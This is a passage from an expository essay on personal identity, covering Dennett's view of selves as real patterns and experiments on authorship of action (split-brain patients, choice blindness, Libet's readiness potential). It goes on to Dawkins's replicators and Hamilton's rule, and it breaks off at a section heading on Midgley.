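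The same approach helps explain what it could mean for one body to have two selves. Imagine a man who cheats on 5 per cent of occasions at home and 95 per cent at work, with 450 occasions in each place. Overall he cheats half the time, so using that single rate doesn't shorten the record of his behaviour, which takes 900 bits. Using separate rates for home and work shortens it to about 258 bits. Still, most people would call him a hypocrite rather than two people. The case for two selves is stronger if his memories, handwriting and projects all change along with his honesty, because the same split then shortens the record of each. Gładziejewski likewise suggests that a model with two or more selves might best compress the behaviour of people in some dissociative states. The test doesn't specify how much shorter the record must become before we should count a second self.

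Gładziejewski is mainly interested in compression that happens inside the brain. On the theory he favours, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its model when the predictions are wrong. The person's own actions cause some of this input, such as the feeling of keys under the fingertips or the hunger of someone who always skips breakfast. The brain can predict this input with a simpler model by positing a single cause, "me". Regularities over very short periods give rise to the minimal self, and those over months and years to the narrative self.

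This would explain why people believe they have selves even when nobody is interpreting them. But a model with one cause can predict well even when there are many causes. Sailors can find their position by supposing that the stars all lie on one sphere, though they don't. If the brain predicts its input well with a model of a single self, the input has a real pattern, but that pattern need not come from a single thing inside the head.

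### Realism or instrumentalism

Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity drew criticism from both sides. Peter Smith thought that centres of gravity were useful simplifications but strictly false, while Fred Dretske thought they were perfectly real. Dennett replied by inventing "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he had ever lost. Like a centre of gravity, it is an abstract object, but it is useless. He suggested that when people call centres of gravity real, they mean that these are *good* abstract objects, which help to represent real forces.

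Dennett's mild realism lies between the views of two other American philosophers. Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only in the observer's mind. Dennett answered that astrologers' followers see patterns too, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others". At the other extreme, Jerry Fodor thought beliefs were real only if the brain contained matching structures, like sentences in a language of thought. On Fodor's view, a neat process in the brain produces the pattern, and noise then obscures it, as with the black squares.

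Dennett answered Fodor with another set of frames, made in nearly the opposite way. He started with dots clustered loosely around five points, so that the dark areas had no edges. Then he repeatedly applied a simple program that looked at three dots in a column and made them all the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp edges that he had not drawn. He thought language similarly imposes sharp distinctions on the mind, because words divide into distinct categories even though the dispositions behind them don't. When the woman says "I'm an honest person", she may be making a vague disposition sound more definite than it is.

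*Real Patterns* doesn't explain very clearly what it means for something to be mildly real, as *Emergence Explained* complains. Dennett was a realist about whether a pattern exists. He held that whether the data have a shorter description is a mathematical fact, even if nobody can see the pattern. He notes that one of his frames would look random to us if he printed it as a string of hexadecimal digits. He was close to an instrumentalist about which of the real patterns we should use. That is a practical question, because a simple description with many errors may suit us better than a complicated one with few. He declined to choose between the two labels and said that his view was clearer than either.

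Some versions of the idea blur these two questions. In *Everett and Structure*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace proposed what he called Dennett's criterion. Under it, whether a pattern is real depends on how useful it is to theories that include it. *The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) objects that whether a noisy checkerboard is real would then depend on the margin of error somebody wanted, and that a fundamental theory, which has no such margin, would leave the checkerboard out. Dennett can answer that "black squares with 25 per cent noise" is true of some of his frames, whether or not people find that much noise tolerable. According to *Computational Mechanics*, he was the first to make predictors that tolerate error central to an account of what patterns are.

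### When interpretations disagree

Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who bet on what a woman called Ella will do, each using a different account of her beliefs and desires. Both do well, and both dismiss their mistakes as noise. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argues that even if she does, Brown's account need not be the better one, because Jones may have been right about other things that Brown got wrong, such as whether she would order the steak or the lobster. He thinks that if both accounts are equally compact and reliable in the long run, there is no deeper fact about which one gives her real beliefs.

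The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which measure the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejected this comparison because Brown and Jones make different predictions, whereas switching temperature scales never changes a prediction. He accepted that some interpretations are just wrong. Someone who insists that Ella wasn't suicidal, and that she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, will have to invent more and more details to defend that explanation.

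This result is uncomfortable when applied to selves, because Ella is in despair on Brown's interpretation but not on Jones's, and people who knew her would want to know whether she was. Dennett shows only that two interpretations could stay tied. People reveal themselves in so many ways that further evidence will probably break most ties. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test that should also help, under which a system has a pattern only if a short program can interpret it as having one. The story about the chocolates would do badly on this test, because each new excuse would make the program longer.

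McAllister thinks there are far too many patterns, because any set of data can be split into any pattern you like plus a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, split sea-level measurements in several ways. One pattern is the bulge at the equator, caused by the earth's rotation. Another is that the sea is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because of differences in gravity. McAllister sees no principled way to deny that other splits have causes too, and concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. Dennett had planned to reply to every chapter of the book in which this argument appears, according to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), but he died before he could.

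Dennett could have replied that his test does exclude most patterns. An arrangement of dots chosen at random will match about half the dots in one of his frames. Using it to describe the frame would take about 900 bits for the mismatches, plus up to 900 more to specify the arrangement. This saves nothing over listing the frame's 900 dots directly, so the test excludes the arrangement without needing an arbitrary threshold.

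McAllister argues more convincingly that the same cause can operate amid different noise, so its pattern can compress one set of data well and another badly. For example, Dennett's frame with 50 per cent noise came from the same program as his other frames, but describing it in terms of squares doesn't shorten the description. Compressibility is therefore an unreliable guide to what produced the data, which matters if we are looking for the author of a person's acts.

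### Patterns and causes

*Emergence Explained* accepts that higher-level things such as billiard balls are real. But it holds that the only forces in nature are the fundamental ones, so the interactions of higher-level things are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no causal power of their own. If so, the woman's character might be a real pattern that causes nothing.

Dennett replies in a footnote to *Real Patterns*, where he asks readers to compare how well a "Free Lunch" sign would draw a crowd in New York and in Tokyo. The sign's effect depends much more on what passers-by take it to mean than on its colour or lettering. Ladyman gives a similar example from physics. Heating a gas raises its pressure, and we rightly call the temperature the cause, though every change in temperature is also a change in the molecules. The details of the molecules' movements don't matter as long as the temperature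 is the same. But Ladyman says higher-level things act through their parts, so they don't intervene from above.

Dennett goes too far when he says that finding a predictive pattern of this kind means finding a causal power. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle back up won't stop the rain. We know the sign's meaning is a cause because changing the meaning changes the size of the crowd. Ladyman doesn't think even gliders are genuine causes, because the mechanism that makes them work is hidden in the computer running the game.

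To show that selves are causes, we would have to change something about a person's self and see whether her behavior changed. The shyness experiment that Velleman cites roughly does this, but it changed only how people explained their own anxiety, and such self-descriptions are only part of what Dennett means by a self.

### How exact is a self?

Comparing selves to centres of gravity makes selves look more precise than they are, because engineers have a formula for centres of gravity and nobody has one for selves. To write one, we would first have to decide whether the data include only what a person does or also what she says and feels, and how much extra accuracy would justify a longer description. Dennett had to make some similar decisions to define the centre of population of the United States, such as measuring each inhabitant's position from the navel, but after that the answer was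 exact.

The American philosopher John Haugeland looked for something besides prediction to make patterns definite. According to a contributor to an online reading group (*Reading for Feburary*, 2016), Haugeland thought that we perceive an object by grasping a pattern, and that this perception is objective only if standards govern what such an object can be. Under the rules of chess, for example, a piece that is allowed to move diagonally is not a rook, whatever its shape. The standards for selves are looser. We expect people to keep their promises and to own up to what they did last week. When they don't, we usually blame them instead of concluding that somebody else did it. This habit probably makes selves more definite than they would be if we only wanted to predict one another.

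Ladyman argues that scientists accept an object as real when independent kinds of evidence point to it, as happened with atoms. Gliders fail this test because the only evidence for them is the record of the cells. Selves might pass if speech, memory and movement all pointed to the same number of selves in a body. Some vagueness about that number would not stop selves from counting as real. The number of tectonic plates also depends on how geologists define them, but everyone agrees about the major ones.

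It can also be vague whether a self is the same one over time. Gładziejewski imagines pausing the Game of Life and swapping two cells between one glider and another. When the game resumes, there are still two gliders, but nothing in the game determines which is which. He takes this to show that if a self is a pattern, it has no hidden core to keep it the same. Whether people then conclude that selves exist depends on whether they think a self must have such a core. If the owner of the wallet met the woman again in twenty years, when she had forgotten the bus and become a thief, Dennett could describe how far the old pattern had continued. On his view, there would be no further fact about whether she was the same self.

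## What experiments show about an inner author

Dennett thought that no one has an inner author, a single controller in the head that receives all of a person's experiences and starts all her acts. Such a controller could explain why treating her as a single self helps us predict her. It would not have to be a soul, since a small region of the brain could play this role.

Four groups of experiments seem to support him. But most of them test what people say about their own acts, and people can be wrong about why they acted even if an inner author did the acting. The woman who returned the wallet may believe she did it out of kindness when she was afraid of getting caught. That would be a failure of self-knowledge, and it wouldn't show whether she has an inner author.

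### The Cartesian Theatre and multiple drafts

René Descartes thought that signals from the senses had to reach the pineal gland, a small organ in the middle of the brain, before anyone could be conscious of them. In his view, the gland passed them to the immaterial mind, which sent its decisions back the same way. In a 1992 paper written with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne, Dennett argued that scientists had dropped the immaterial mind but still tended to imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together for somebody to witness. Dennett called this place the Cartesian Theatre.

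Dennett and Kinsbourne point out that nothing in the brain's anatomy suggests such a meeting place. It would also explain very little. If one part of the brain watches and makes the decisions, we still have to explain how that part does so. Either this remains a mystery or we divide the part into smaller ones that do the jobs we thought the rest of the brain was doing.

They also argue that the Theatre gets timing wrong. Light travels faster than sound, but the brain takes longer to process light, and for events about ten metres away the two differences cancel out. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel arrived at this figure by measuring how quickly people pressed a button, which provides a clear finishing line. To say whether the light or the sound reached *consciousness* first, we would need a finishing line inside the brain, but the light might arrive first at one place and the sound at another.

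Dennett and Kinsbourne instead proposed the "multiple drafts" model, in which many processes in different parts of the brain interpret events in parallel and keep revising their results for hundreds of milliseconds. Once one process has detected that a spot is red, for example, the brain doesn't have to inspect the color again elsewhere. Some results soon fade, while others affect what the person says, remembers or does next. A person questioned at different moments may give different accounts, none of which is the final version.

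Dennett and Kinsbourne's main example is a 1970s experiment in which Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau flashed a coloured spot, then a spot of a different colour a short distance away. People saw one spot that moved and abruptly changed colour about halfway, yet their brains had no information about the new colour until the second flash. Perhaps the brain delays the experience and edits it before the person becomes conscious of it. Dennett calls this explanation Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials. Or perhaps people experience two separate spots, and the brain immediately replaces the memory, which he calls Orwellian, after the rewriting of history in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Both explanations predict the same reports and behaviour. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no fact about which is right, because the difference would only matter if there were a Theatre with a definite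 moment of entry.

A brain can represent one event as earlier than another even if it represents the later event first. "Time and the Observer," by Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne, compares this with the British Empire in 1815, when soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans fifteen days after diplomats in Belgium had signed a peace treaty. A commander in Calcutta might hear about the battle before he heard about the treaty, but he could work out the true order from the dates on the letters.

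The coloured spots are evidence against a Theatre that shows things in the order in which they arrive. They don't rule out a central editor that runs half a second late, and someone who believes in one can say that the Stalinesque explanation is true even if no test could confirm it. Others have suggested that a content becomes conscious when its activity passes some threshold across much of the cortex, at a moment scientists could measure. Dennett and Kinsbourne preferred this to a central place, but replied that such moments wouldn't determine the order in which a person experiences things unless the brain itself could detect that order.

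### Patients with a divided brain

The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to control severe epilepsy. After the operation, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. The left hemisphere controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives an example. A blindfolded patient holding a comb in the left hand can't say what it is, but will comb their hair with it when asked to use it.

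Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began these experiments in the 1960s. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the most famous one, in which experimenters showed a picture of a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. He then picked matching cards, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel, to go with the snow, with his left. When the experimenter asked why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He wasn't lying, because the information about the snow had never reached the part of his brain that produced the answer. Gazzaniga attributes the patient's plausible explanation to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere.

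More recent patients do the same. TJ, a woman who had the operation at 49, could not arrange four cubes into a square with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her eyesight. She copied most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. Both patients were wrong about themselves. But surgery had deprived them of information that other people have, so we can't assume that most people's explanations of themselves are equally unreliable.

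Dennett was more interested in how split-brain patients manage to act as one person. His essay on narrative gravity describes patients who had to identify an object in a bag by touch, using the left hand. Touch signals go to the opposite hemisphere, but pain signals go to both. Some patients holding a pencil pressed its point into their palm. The pain gave them enough of a hint to start guessing aloud, and their own smiles signaled when a guess was getting close. No single controller of both hemispheres arranged this. Dennett agreed with Gazzaniga that normal brains probably coordinate themselves through similar tricks, and that the unity people feel is partly an illusion.

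Yair Pinto and colleagues, in *Split brain* (2017), examined whether cutting the corpus callosum creates two conscious subjects. They studied two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Neither could compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But both could tell when something had appeared anywhere in view, and they did much better than chance at reporting where and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This was true even when they were confident of having seen the object. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver.

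Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that each hemisphere could be picking up cues from the other. A tiny movement of the eyes or face might be enough to indicate where something had appeared. One earlier patient, Joe, learned to name digits on his left by playing a guessing game with himself, guessing aloud while his left hand pointed up or down. This looks like two agents in conversation, but it could also be one man who knew the answer and had trouble saying it.

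Researchers from both camps then wrote a review together, *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They list three ways the patients might keep some unity, which could all operate together: nerve pathways deeper in the brain, each hemisphere's partial control of the arm on its own side, and cueing. They agree that the evidence can't show whether consciousness is split. A patient might contain two agents who coordinate their behaviour, or one agent whose experience resembles a film with the sound out of step. The patient in *Visual integration across fixation* was very poor at matching things on his left with things on his right, but felt confident that he was doing well. This makes confidence a less convincing guide to what such patients consciously perceive.

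A surgeon cutting a patient's corpus callosum had to stop early because an artery was becoming congested, which left about a centimetre of fibres intact at the back. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared this patient, BT, with three people whose corpus callosum was completely cut. They touched a finger on one of the patient's hands, out of sight, and asked the patient to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. They also asked blindfolded patients to name objects by touch.

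| Patient | Fibres left | Touch located, same hand | Touch located, other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | none | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | none | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | none | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Guessing would give a score of 20 or 25 per cent. The researchers had expected BT to share visual information between his hemispheres but not touch, because textbooks assign touch to fibres further forward. He did well on every test. Brain scans were consistent with this result. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients who kept some fibres, while a complete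 cut disrupted this coordination.

Some of these scores rest on very few attempts. BT and NR differ by one object in the last column, and the clearest contrast is TJ's 26 out of 26 against 4 out of 30. The researchers also tested BT about six years after his operation and the others six months to three years after theirs, so his brain had had longer to adapt. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, suspects that most adaptation happens in the first year. If so, TJ and LJ had also had enough time to adapt.

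Bekir and colleagues say that their three complete cases show no sign of the undivided responding that Pinto reported. That is a fair challenge to his findings about behaviour, but failing to transfer information from one hand to the other doesn't make somebody two people. The person might have one inner author who has lost contact with half the brain, or no inner author at all. BT's results don't decide between these possibilities either, since his remaining fibres could be carrying messages to an inner author as easily as between parts of the brain that are equals.

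If a complete cut produced two conscious agents, it would refute the idea of an indivisible inner author, but it would be compatible with the brain having had two possible inner authors all along. So far, the split-brain experiments give firm evidence only that people can sincerely misreport why they acted.

### Defending a choice you did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to get false explanations from people with intact brains. In 2005 they showed 120 volunteers fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the fifteen trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

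People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70 per cent still went undetected after the experiment was over. Some volunteers gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected. One said that he liked earrings, which can't have been the reason for his choice because the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

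*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they invented for choices they hadn't made, and found no significant difference in certainty, detail, emotion or complexity. People may therefore invent the reasons for their real choices as well, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because a mistaken witness can sound as sure as a reliable one.

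*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications of the effect beyond faces, with consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms. It also argues that forgetting isn't enough to explain the effect. How often people miss the swaps is less clear. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people covertly detect them. If many people half-notice and keep quiet, perhaps because they trust the experimenter more than themselves, the 13 per cent understates how well they keep track of their choices, and some of their explanations may be attempts to be polite.

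The experiment is evidence against accurate self-knowledge, but not against an inner author. The volunteers chose between two faces before the trick took place, so an inner author with a preference for brown eyes could have made every choice and had no part in the explanations that followed.

Choice blindness gives some support to Dennett's idea that people revise themselves as they tell their stories. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites other experiments in which people who received something they hadn't chosen came to prefer it. A volunteer who defends a choice he never made may become someone who would make it. Velleman would expect this, since he thinks people try to live up to what they say about themselves.

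### Feeling like the author

Another experiment looked at the *feeling* of having done something on purpose. In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that people get this feeling when a thought about an act comes just before the act and fits it, and no other cause is obvious. If so, they reasoned, supplying a fitting thought just before an act should produce the feeling.

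Fifty-one students each had a partner who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for the experimenters. Both put their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and slowly moved a cursor around a picture full of little objects, taken from the children's book *I Spy*. About every thirty seconds they had to stop, and each rated how much he or she had intended the stop, from 0 to 100. The student heard music and occasional words through headphones.

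On some trials the partner had secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan, and the student heard the word "swan" at about that time. Students gave an average rating of about 60 when the word came five seconds or one second before the stop, and about 45 when it came thirty seconds before or one second after. The word did not seem to affect how they moved the cursor, since on trials where the partner wasn't forcing anything, hearing the name of an object didn't make the pair stop any closer to it.

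So a well-timed thought can make people feel more responsible for something that another person did. But the difference was only about fifteen points, and the situation was unusually ambiguous. The students had to estimate how much of a shared movement was theirs, whereas the woman who returned the wallet pressed the doorbell by herself.

People also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognize their own actions. In the early 1990s, many schools and clinics used facilitated communication, in which a person who could not speak typed while a helper steadied their hand. When researchers showed the two different pictures in controlled tests, the typed answer named the picture the helper had seen. The helpers had been writing the messages without feeling that they were.

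Together these cases show that the feeling of authorship is usually right but can be wrong. Wegner went much further and called conscious will an "illusion", a word that Dennett and others dispute. His evidence concerns how people judge whether an act is theirs. People could get this wrong with or without an inner author, so their mistakes don't show that no such author exists.

### Libet's clock

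Benjamin Libet, an American physiologist, tried to measure when acts begin. In the best-known experiment, which he and his colleagues published in 1983, five people watched a spot of light circle a screen like a clock hand, once every 2.56 seconds. They flicked a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, and afterwards said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move.

Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. It is too faint to see in a single trial, so Libet averaged forty movements at a time. When people said they had not planned ahead, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved. By their own account, they felt the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle moved. Libet concluded that the brain had begun the movement unconsciously, about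 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of wanting to make it.

Libet thought consciousness could still veto a movement, though not start it. He believed people often report the urge to move slightly too early, so he put it at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which left enough time for a veto. Dennett and Kinsbourne object that a veto would also be a conscious decision, so by Libet's reasoning it should need its own unconscious build-up.

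John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues reported a much longer gap in 2008. They scanned the brains of fourteen people who could freely choose to press a left or right button, and found patterns that predicted which button they would press up to ten seconds later. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, which suggests a slight leaning towards one button rather than a decision.

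There are now good reasons not to take Libet's result at face value. If we did, it would count against an inner author who starts each movement by consciously wanting to make it, but not against one who decides unconsciously before the person becomes aware of the decision.

### Noise before a movement

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 2012 that the readiness potential does not reflect a decision to move. They modelled the brain as adding up weak signals in favour of moving, and making the movement when the total reaches a threshold. In each short time step Δt, the total x changes by

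Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, constant push, which comes from having agreed to move sooner or later. The total leaks away at rate k. The last term is random noise, where ξ is a new random number at every step and c scales it.

Suppose the push, I, is 0.11 and the leak rate, k, is 0.5. The push and the leak balance when the total, x, is 0.22, because 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11. If the threshold is 0.3, the push alone will never produce a movement. But the noise makes the total wander around 0.22, and sooner or later it will reach 0.3.

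Libet lined up the recordings at the moment of movement and averaged the activity that came before it. Each of those recordings must end at the threshold, so their average climbs towards it, much like a readiness potential. At other times the total climbed part of the way and sank back, but no movement followed, so these episodes never entered the average. The average therefore doesn't show that each movement began when the curve started to rise.

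Schurger's group tested this by playing a click while people were waiting to move and asking them to press a button as soon as they heard it. Their quickest responses tended to come when the electrical activity had already drifted toward a readiness potential. This fits the model, because the total would already be near the threshold at those moments. On this account, the brain becomes committed to moving at about the time people say they feel the urge, rather than 550 milliseconds before the movement.

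The philosopher Alfred Mele reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, in a chapter of a collection edited by Nadel and Sinnott-Armstrong. He points out that when people have to press a button at a signal, the muscle moves within about 230 milliseconds. They must form the intention to press *now* after the signal, so such an intention seems to produce a movement in less than a quarter of a second. Whatever was happening 550 milliseconds before the movement in Libet's experiment was more likely a growing inclination. This assumes that once the intention forms, acting on a signal and acting on a whim use the same machinery, which is plausible but unproven.

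The noise model, in which random fluctuations settle when the hand moves, may be less of a problem for an inner author than it seems. Libet had asked people to move at no particular time and for no particular reason, and leaving the moment to noise is a sensible way to do that. In a 2019 experiment, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared this kind of choice with one that mattered by having participants choose between charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity would get a donation of up to $1,000, and in others both would get the same amount whatever the participant chose. The usual readiness potential came before the pointless choices, but was weak or absent before the ones that mattered.

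The reported times are also shaky. William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep just after people pressed a button, and found that the later the beep came, the later people said they had decided to press. Tomáš Dominik and colleagues had some volunteers report the time of their urge to move before doing any other timing task. These volunteers gave about the same time for the urge as for the movement itself, while those who had first practised timing the movement put the urge earlier. People seem to partly work out when they must have decided, instead of reading it off the clock.

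Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese combined the results of such experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis. Like Libet, they found that overall, brain activity came first, then the reported urge, then the movement. But only six studies had measured the gap between the brain activity and the urge, the one that matters for free will, and its size was very uncertain.

### Whether "you" come too late

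Dennett had objected to Libet's conclusion long before most of this evidence appeared. People find the experiment disturbing, he thought, because they imagine themselves in the Cartesian Theatre, watching a recording of decisions that somebody else made half a second earlier. In his view, there is no such audience. The build-up in the brain, the urge, the flick of the wrist and the judgement about the clock are all things the person does, and together they take several hundred milliseconds. You could be late only if you were something smaller than this whole process, receiving the result at the end.

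Dennett and Kinsbourne also deny that the urge becomes conscious at an exact moment. The brain represents the spot's position, brightness and motion in different places and at different times, so there is no single instant at which the spot and the urge come together. They say matching the two is so unnatural a task that it creates the result it is meant to measure. The beep experiment and the practice effect fit this view well, but they also fit the more ordinary idea that the urge has an exact time and people are bad at reporting it. They therefore support Dennett's suspicion of the method more than his claim that there is no exact time to measure.

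Dennett and Kinsbourne preferred an experiment by the neurologist Grey Walter, who had implanted electrodes in some patients' brains. The patients looked at slides and pressed a button whenever they wanted the next one. The button was a dummy, and a burst of activity in the part of the brain that controls movement advanced the projector directly. The patients were startled because the projector seemed to anticipate their decisions. They found themselves pressing the button while worrying that doing so would skip a slide.

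Dennett and Kinsbourne explain this without a gap between a decision and the awareness of it, though it looks like direct evidence of one. In their account, when somebody presses a button, the brain expects to see the effect after a certain delay, and here the effect came too soon. Walter could have measured the delay by slowing the projector until the surprise went away, but apparently he never did. That would have shown when the brain expects a new slide, but not when the decision became conscious.

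Dennett made a related remark in *Freedom Evolves* about the libertarian philosopher Robert Kane, who looked for a small place in decision-making where chance could enter. "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything," he wrote. In *Who are you*, a blog post about the book, Gerwitz (2003) asks why the self should then grow to the size of the brain and stop there, when it could include the rest of the body. Dennett doesn't need a sharp boundary, given what he says about selves as patterns, but the question exposes a gap in his answer. A hiccup comes from my nervous system too, and nobody thinks I am its author in the way I am the author of a letter. For a person to be the author of an act, the process that produces it must not only happen inside them but also respond to what they want and know, as the woman's did when she read the address on the licence.

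The philosopher Stephen Morris describes Dennett's defence against Wegner and Libet as a conceptual point about the self, and he rejects it. Morris is right that Dennett can't settle everything by redefining the self to include unconscious processes. If scientists discovered that conscious thinking never affects what people do, most of us would be alarmed, and being told that the unconscious processes were part of us all along would not help much.

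Libet's experiment doesn't come close to showing this. His volunteers flicked their wrists because they had heard and understood his instructions and consciously agreed to take part. The readiness potential concerns only the moment they picked. Similarly, the woman who found the wallet had all afternoon to think about what to do with it. A recording of the last half-second before she pressed the doorbell might help explain when her finger moved, but it would leave out nearly everything that led her to go to the door.

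## Dawkins on genes, memes and blame

Dawkins traces human behaviour to the natural selection that shaped our brains over millions of years, a far longer period than the half-second before an act that Libet studied. His biology does not rule out selves or responsibility, though many readers thought it did because he called genes selfish and bodies "survival machines". In 2006 he did argue that blame is irrational, but biology alone is not enough to support that argument.

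### Replicators and vehicles

Dawkins defines a replicator as anything that exists in copies and can affect how many more are made. Genes are the main example. His term for a body that carries and protects replicators is a vehicle. Mice, oak trees and people are all vehicles. A single gene can survive as copies for millions of years, whereas vehicles die and sexual reproduction breaks up their combinations of genes. Dawkins concluded that natural selection preserves genes in the long run, and that bodies are how genes reach the next generation.

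This view helps to explain why animals help one another. Biologists used to say that animals did so for the good of the species. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins 1981) explains that most biologists gave this up because natural selection does not operate among species, and can operate among groups only under very special conditions. It favours animals that succeed in getting copies of their genes into future generations, including copies that their relatives carry. Biologists call this success inclusive fitness. Dawkins thought the idea so easy to misunderstand that biologists would do better to ask directly which genes survive. For example, genes that make mothers care for their young tend to outlast genes that make mothers neglect them, because the young can inherit these genes and are more likely to survive if cared for.

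W. D. Hamilton had worked out the arithmetic in 1964. A gene for helping a relative will spread if

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and B is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result. The relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of the same gene from a shared ancestor. For full sisters it is 1/2. If a squirrel gives up one offspring and her sister has three more, the gain is 1.5 against a loss of 1, so a selfish gene can spread by making her act unselfishly. If she did the same for a first cousin, r would be 1/8 and the gain only 0.375, so the gene would die out.

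Thousands of genes build a body that behaves as one agent, even though each gene spreads only by being copied. Dawkins compared them to rowers, who can win only if their boat does. In *The Extended Phenotype* he explained why the genes in a body tend to succeed or fail together. A gene that affects a mouse's eyes and one that affects its liver both leave the mouse in its sperm or eggs, and each normally has a one-in-two chance of getting into any given one, so both depend on the mouse surviving and breeding. The mouse also grows from a single cell, so all its cells carry nearly the same genes and have little to gain by competing with one another.

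The unity breaks down when these conditions fail. Some house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it. A male with one copy passes it to around 90 per cent of his young instead of half, and it persists even though young with two copies often die or are sterile. A parasite's genes don't depend on its host's eggs or sperm. One kind of fluke gets into sheep when they eat infected ants, and infected ants climb to the tips of grass blades, where sheep graze. Asking what is good for the fluke helps predict what such an ant will do.

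Nearly all of a mouse's genes benefit from the same outcomes, so selection has produced an animal that behaves as though it had one set of aims. This gives a biological reason why Dennett's intentional stance works so well on animals. But a shared aim doesn't require a single controller, just as a crew without a cox can still row in time. A mouse has this unity without promises, plans or a life story, so unity can be only one ingredient of a human self.

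### Rebelling against the replicators

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins wrote that genes created us, "body and mind", and critics took him to mean that genes fix what people do. He spent a chapter of *The Extended Phenotype* rejecting that view. When geneticists talk about a gene for a trait, they mean a gene that causes differences in that trait between individuals in some environment. Dawkins pointed out that in this sense there could be a gene for reading. If one version of a gene causes dyslexia, the other version is a gene for reading, even though everyone has to be taught to read.

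He also saw no general reason why the effects of genes should be harder to reverse than the effects of upbringing. For example, some kinds of short-sightedness are inherited, but glasses correct them, while people who grow up speaking only one language often have an accent when they learn another that practice never removes.

Dawkins separated this question from determinism in the philosophers' sense. He argued that if physical causes determine everything a person does, it makes no difference whether some of those causes are genes. A man who blames his infidelity on his DNA has no better excuse than one who blames it on his schooling. In 1982 Dawkins left open whether determinism would excuse them both.

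Dawkins ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* by claiming that people, alone on earth, can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". He counted memes as well as genes as replicators, which makes it hard to see who is left to rebel. Genes built the brain, and most of the ideas in it came from other people. If the rebel is something other than genes and memes, it looks a lot like the soul that Dawkins wanted to do without.

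In the case of genes, Dawkins had a good explanation of how the whole person can rebel, with no need for a soul. Genes work by controlling how cells make proteins, which is too slow for deciding what a body should do from one moment to the next. They can only build a brain that makes its own decisions, with desires that tended to spread genes in the past. Dawkins compared them to a chess programmer, who can't help the program once a game has started. Such a brain can pursue its desires without spreading any genes. His example was contraception, which lets people satisfy a desire that evolved because it led to children, without having the children.

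Memes are more difficult, because people have to use some memes to resist others. Suppose the woman on the bus grew up believing that finders are keepers, and changed her mind after hearing a sermon about honesty. The sermon's message was also a meme. Dawkins could say that she used ideas she already had to compare the two, and kept the one that seemed better supported. But this answer works only if a person can weigh reasons, and he said very little about what such a person is.

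### Midgley's attack

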